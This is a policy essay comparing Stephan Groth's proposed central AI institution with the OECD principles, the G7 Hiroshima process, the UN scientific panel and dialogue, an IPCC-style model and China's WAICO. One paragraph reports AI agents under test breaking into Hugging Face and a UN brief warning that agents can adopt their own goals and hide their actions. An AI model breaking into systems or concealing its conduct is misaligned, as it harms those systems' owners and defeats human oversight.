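### Did he give up on the central institution?

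Groth neither withdraws nor mentions the charter or the congress in the 2021 essay or the later interviews. The proposal stayed in print, since the paperback of *Solomon's Code* came out in 2021 as *The AI Generation*, but a reissue is weak evidence of what an author still believes. His silence is striking in the interviews about global AI rules, because they gave him obvious openings to bring up the congress.

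Groth came to accept the clubs he had once warned against. He also expected rival spheres to last for decades, so he could not have expected the United States and China to submit to one AI body soon. But much of this is forecasting, often for business audiences, and doesn't necessarily mean that he wanted a divided world or had abandoned the idea of a single body. He continued to say that some rules must be global and that long-term reintegration would be better.

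The texts better support the view that he saw looser coordination as a stage on the way to something global. The 2021 essay calls for interoperability "in the short run", and he described the US-China commission as a first step. But he had become vague about what the global arrangement would be. He spoke of integration, regulation and data accords, and never said that clubs or joint commissions should eventually produce a permanent institution with a charter. The idea that they should is an inference from his earlier work.

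In Groth's two spheres, products, laws and careers would develop for decades around conflicting standards, which could make a common institution harder to create at the end than it was in 2018. The global trade system also grew from a small group, but its members shared one set of rules from the beginning. Twenty-three countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947, later members joined it, and it led to the WTO in 1995.

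## How do his proposals compare with OECD, G7 and UN efforts and an IPCC for AI?

Several international bodies now do parts of the job that Groth and Nitzberg proposed for a single institution. The oldest is the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies that agrees on economic standards. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, runs a voluntary scheme for companies that develop AI. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a forum for debate in August 2025, and China and 28 other states signed a treaty to create their own AI organisation in July 2026. No available document shows that Groth influenced any of these bodies, and their similarity to his plan does not prove that he did.

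| | Who has a seat | What it produces | Does it bind? | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth's institution | Governments, companies, academics, civil society | Analysis, public debate, a charter | Unclear | Never set up |
| OECD AI principles and Global Partnership on AI | Governments, with outside experts advising | Principles, policy data, reports | No | Principles revised in 2024; Partnership now part of the OECD |
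| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven governments and the EU | A code of conduct and company reports | No | Reporting scheme updated in May |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly assessments and short briefs | No | First report in July, first brief in September |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states, with companies, academics and civil society | Debate and a summary | No | First session in July; one more planned |
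| World AI Cooperation Organization | States only | Training, joint projects, shared standards | The treaty will; its standards may not | Awaiting enough ratifications |

### Principles that almost anyone can sign

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, while Groth was still promoting his congress. Under the principles, AI should respect human rights and democratic values, people should be able to challenge its results, and somebody should be accountable for it. Governments are also meant to prepare workers for automation, one of the subjects on Groth's list of nine. Governments that adhere to the principles make a political promise and face no penalty for breaking it.

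A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Its members could agree on the text because it is so general. A government can endorse "human-centred values" and still score its citizens. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence against Groth's claim that the world needed a new forum to bridge its differences over values. He wanted countries to argue about the cases that such wording leaves open, such as whether a job applicant may refuse an automated interview.

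The Global Partnership on AI came closer to the mixed membership Groth proposed. Canada and France proposed it in 2018 as an international panel modelled on the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, and launched it in 2020 with 13 other founding members. Experts from universities, companies and civil society ran its projects, but governments controlled its council. China never joined. In 2024 the Partnership merged into the OECD's work on AI, which also includes an observatory that tracks national policies and AI incidents. The Partnership and the observatory together do much of the think-tank work Groth proposed, but nobody uses them to negotiate rights in public.

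The G7's Hiroshima process began in 2023 under Japan's presidency and produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies can answer a questionnaire about how they find and reduce risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. No inspector checks the answers, so the scheme lacks anything like the sworn auditors Groth once suggested. The G7 updated the reporting scheme in May 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), but the leaders' texts from their June summit in Évian did not mention the process. The leaders did have a working lunch with technology executives, including the heads of AI companies. Groth wanted companies to negotiate in front of their critics, but a lunch with heads of government gives them influence without those critics present.

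### An IPCC for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research rather than doing its own. Governments agree on the outline of a report, scientists write the chapters, and other experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then go through the short summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to defend the science. The reports may describe the effects of different policies, but governments choose between them.

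A minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence that her own delegation approved, but getting that approval takes time. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, says an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years. On that schedule, an AI report started when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would appear around 2029.

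*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, proposes something similar but much faster. The observatory would run a worldwide database of AI incidents and a registry of the systems with the largest effects. It would pool data on AI spending and uses, and convene working groups on subjects such as jobs and healthcare. It would also draft model laws and publish a yearly report with forecasts for the next two or three years.

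The observatory might, for example, examine the video-interview software that worried Groth. Its registry would list a product that scores millions of applicants, ideally with rules that let outsiders examine the model. The working group on labour markets would estimate whom the product rejects. If an error shut out many applicants, the incident database would record it, and lawyers could draft a model clause giving applicants a human alternative to the software. Each government could then adopt or ignore the clause. The observatory would therefore do Groth's analysis in far more detail than he gave, but would not take on the negotiation.

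Mulgan and colleagues say they would leave it to governments to prescribe policy, but their proposed model law is itself a fairly strong suggestion. They also have no way to make companies register their products, but they propose rewards for whistleblowers, which might get around some secrecy.

Lewis Ho and colleagues compared four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement about opportunities and risks, as the IPCC does for climate. This is the think-tank function applied to the most capable systems. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help countries adopt them and possibly monitor compliance, so it is the nearest match for the enforcement capacity in *Solomon's Code*.

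The other two have no real counterpart in Groth's design. A Frontier AI Collaborative would help poorer countries get access to advanced AI, which might matter more to Nigeria than a seat in a debate. An AI Safety Project would gather researchers and computing power for joint work on AI safety. Ho and colleagues noted that spreading powerful technology also spreads dangerous uses, and that a joint project could draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need them.

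Ho and colleagues started from tasks that advanced AI creates for governments, such as preventing misuse, and none of the four bodies they propose is a congress. The best argument for a congress, which the later proposals dropped from Groth's plan, is that experts can inform his question of how much of a person's life machines should decide, but have no special authority to settle it.

### Two UN bodies instead of one

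The UN came closest to building both of Groth's functions, but it put them in separate bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve three-year terms. The founding resolution, UN (2025), lets the Panel write short thematic briefs "as it deems necessary" in addition to its yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance hosts debate. At its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, all 193 member states met alongside companies, academics and civil society, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a first for an international AI forum.

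Governments disagreed about how separate science and politics should be. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a loose channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any such channel. Groth's plan would have pleased developing countries more, since his analysts would have worked inside an institution where governments had seats.

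The Panel soon showed what an independent body can publish. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 21 September the Panel had published a brief on the incident, which warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Under the IPCC's procedure, American delegates could have contested such a sentence about an American company for days. In Groth's institution, OpenAI might have had a seat and perhaps a share in the budget.

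Separation from governments does not remove every conflict of interest, however. Oweke counts four Panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026) alleges in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. A funding tie does not show that anybody changed a finding, but it increases the need for clear rules. A plenary of member states decides the IPCC's rules on conflicts of interest. The resolution that created the AI Panel set out no process for making such rules, so excluding governments from the Panel's scientific work also removed one check on its members.

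The split also weakens the link between the Panel's findings and government decisions. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) dates the report's release to 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. That is probably too little time for a small foreign ministry to study the report's seven subject areas, though a large one can manage it. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A congress might have asked both countries what they intended to do about that. The Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend any policy because they feared politicising the evidence, and no government has to reply to their findings.

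The Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, in which governments ranked help with building capacity first and most other groups ranked safety first. Groth would have wanted a plenary to debate this disagreement, but the Dialogue meets for only two days a year, which leaves little time for it. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientists on the Panel will serve beyond that date, so they may lose the forum that was supposed to discuss their work.

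The IPCC's structure suggests that Groth did not have to choose between independence and relevance. Scientists and governments have different jobs within one organisation, and written procedures specify who may change which text. Groth's essays do not include such a division. If they did, his proposed analysts could answer questions from the plenary without letting the plenary, or a company in it, edit the answers.

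### Is China's new organisation the rival club Groth feared?

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said WAICO had 38 founding members, 曹 and 孙 reported for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

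WAICO does not formally exist yet, because its founding agreement takes effect only after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The Russian government decided to accept it on 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). One more ratification is needed, unless another signatory has already acted with less publicity.

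The mandate is broad but excludes military AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who reviewed the agreement article by article, says it includes work on training, open-source software, technical standards and matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it. Members are also supposed to coordinate their governance rules and promote interoperability, which Groth came to favour in 2021. A Council of member states will decide by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

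If WAICO had 38 members, the quorum would be 26 and 18 votes could carry a decision. If it had only three, two could meet and decide, but both would have to agree, because one vote is less than two-thirds of two. Magliveras mistakenly thinks one vote would be enough. His larger worry, that WAICO could start as little more than an arrangement between two countries, still holds.

WAICO fits Groth's 2018 warning about parallel institutions well in one respect. No G7 member has signed, and TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that analysts see it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) calls it an effort to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues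 summarise feared that WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica would together deepen the division into two camps.

The agreement itself suggests otherwise. Any state may apply to join, and one of WAICO's functions is to bring AI governance closer to the UN process. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's is not the only overlapping membership, since Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had already joined the Global Partnership on AI.

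From Brazil, the older forums can look like the exclusive ones. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, argues that institutions born "only in Washington and its allied forums" would serve their members and leave other countries to manage the consequences. Görgen advises a Brazilian ministry, and Brazil is a founding member of WAICO, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But his complaint is almost the same as Groth's about the Bretton Woods institutions.

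Groth would still find WAICO a disappointing substitute for the congress. Companies may fund it if the Council approves, but they get no seat, and neither do academics or campaigners. Groth wanted China, Russia, India and Nigeria to have a formative voice. China and Russia have signed, but India and Nigeria are not among the 37 signatories listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

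Some participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues dismissed WAICO as mostly optics and said it had few African members, although ten of the first 29 signatories were African. For now, WAICO is a club in its membership but has no rules that could conflict with anyone else's. It would become the rival Groth described if its members adopted technical standards that made their AI products hard to use or sell elsewhere. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the spread of Chinese-led standards.

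### One central body or many

In *Global AI Governance* (2024), Huw Roberts and colleagues oppose creating a major new institution. They argue that the United States and China treat AI as part of their rivalry, that international organisations are already badly gridlocked, and that governments disagree about which AI problems matter most. They think a new body would inherit these problems. They would rather give existing organisations more capacity and improve coordination between them, an approach they say can also adapt faster as the technology changes.

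Klein and Patrick's "regime complex" is a similar idea, and Kerry and colleagues argued for a network of bodies in *Network Architecture for Global AI Policy*, a 2025 Brookings Institution paper. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), which analysed 714 policy documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, recommends cooperating in one field at a time without first seeking agreement on broad principles. By 2021 Groth had himself moved much closer to this position.

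Mulgan and colleagues thought the main danger was the opposite one, "multiple unconnected efforts" that each achieve too little. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support their view. Geneva hosted three UN meetings in the week of 6 July: the Global Dialogue, a summit on AI and a forum on the information society. The Shanghai conference followed ten days later. A ministry with three AI specialists cannot follow all these meetings. A distributed system is easier to start, but it favours governments and companies that can afford to attend everything.

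Magliveras adds that only global regulation is adequate, because private companies develop most AI and operate across borders. He thinks the UN should have provided it. His premise is sound, but common rules do not require a single organisation. For instance, the internet runs on shared technical standards from several bodies, and no world authority makes states adopt them.

A more practical reason to want stronger public institutions, according to Görgen, is that companies are already designing their own. In June and July 2026, he writes, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that American law require outside testing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body to examine new models before release. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a US-led international forum that would make access to the technology depend on accepting its standards.

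Altman's idea has leverage that Groth's lacked, because a government that refused the standards could lose access to the best AI models. But the US government and a few American companies would hold that leverage, and countries that resented it could turn to Chinese models. Several firms are already doing so where American models are less accessible or affordable, according to Tanner and colleagues. The forum might therefore cause the split that Groth wanted a congress to prevent.

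The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law comes close to Groth's charter. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. Governments from other continents, including the United States, helped negotiate it, and companies and civil society groups took part as observers. It needs only five ratifications to take effect, but according to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by August 2026 and none had ratified it. China, whose agreement Groth's charter would also need, did not take part in the negotiations.
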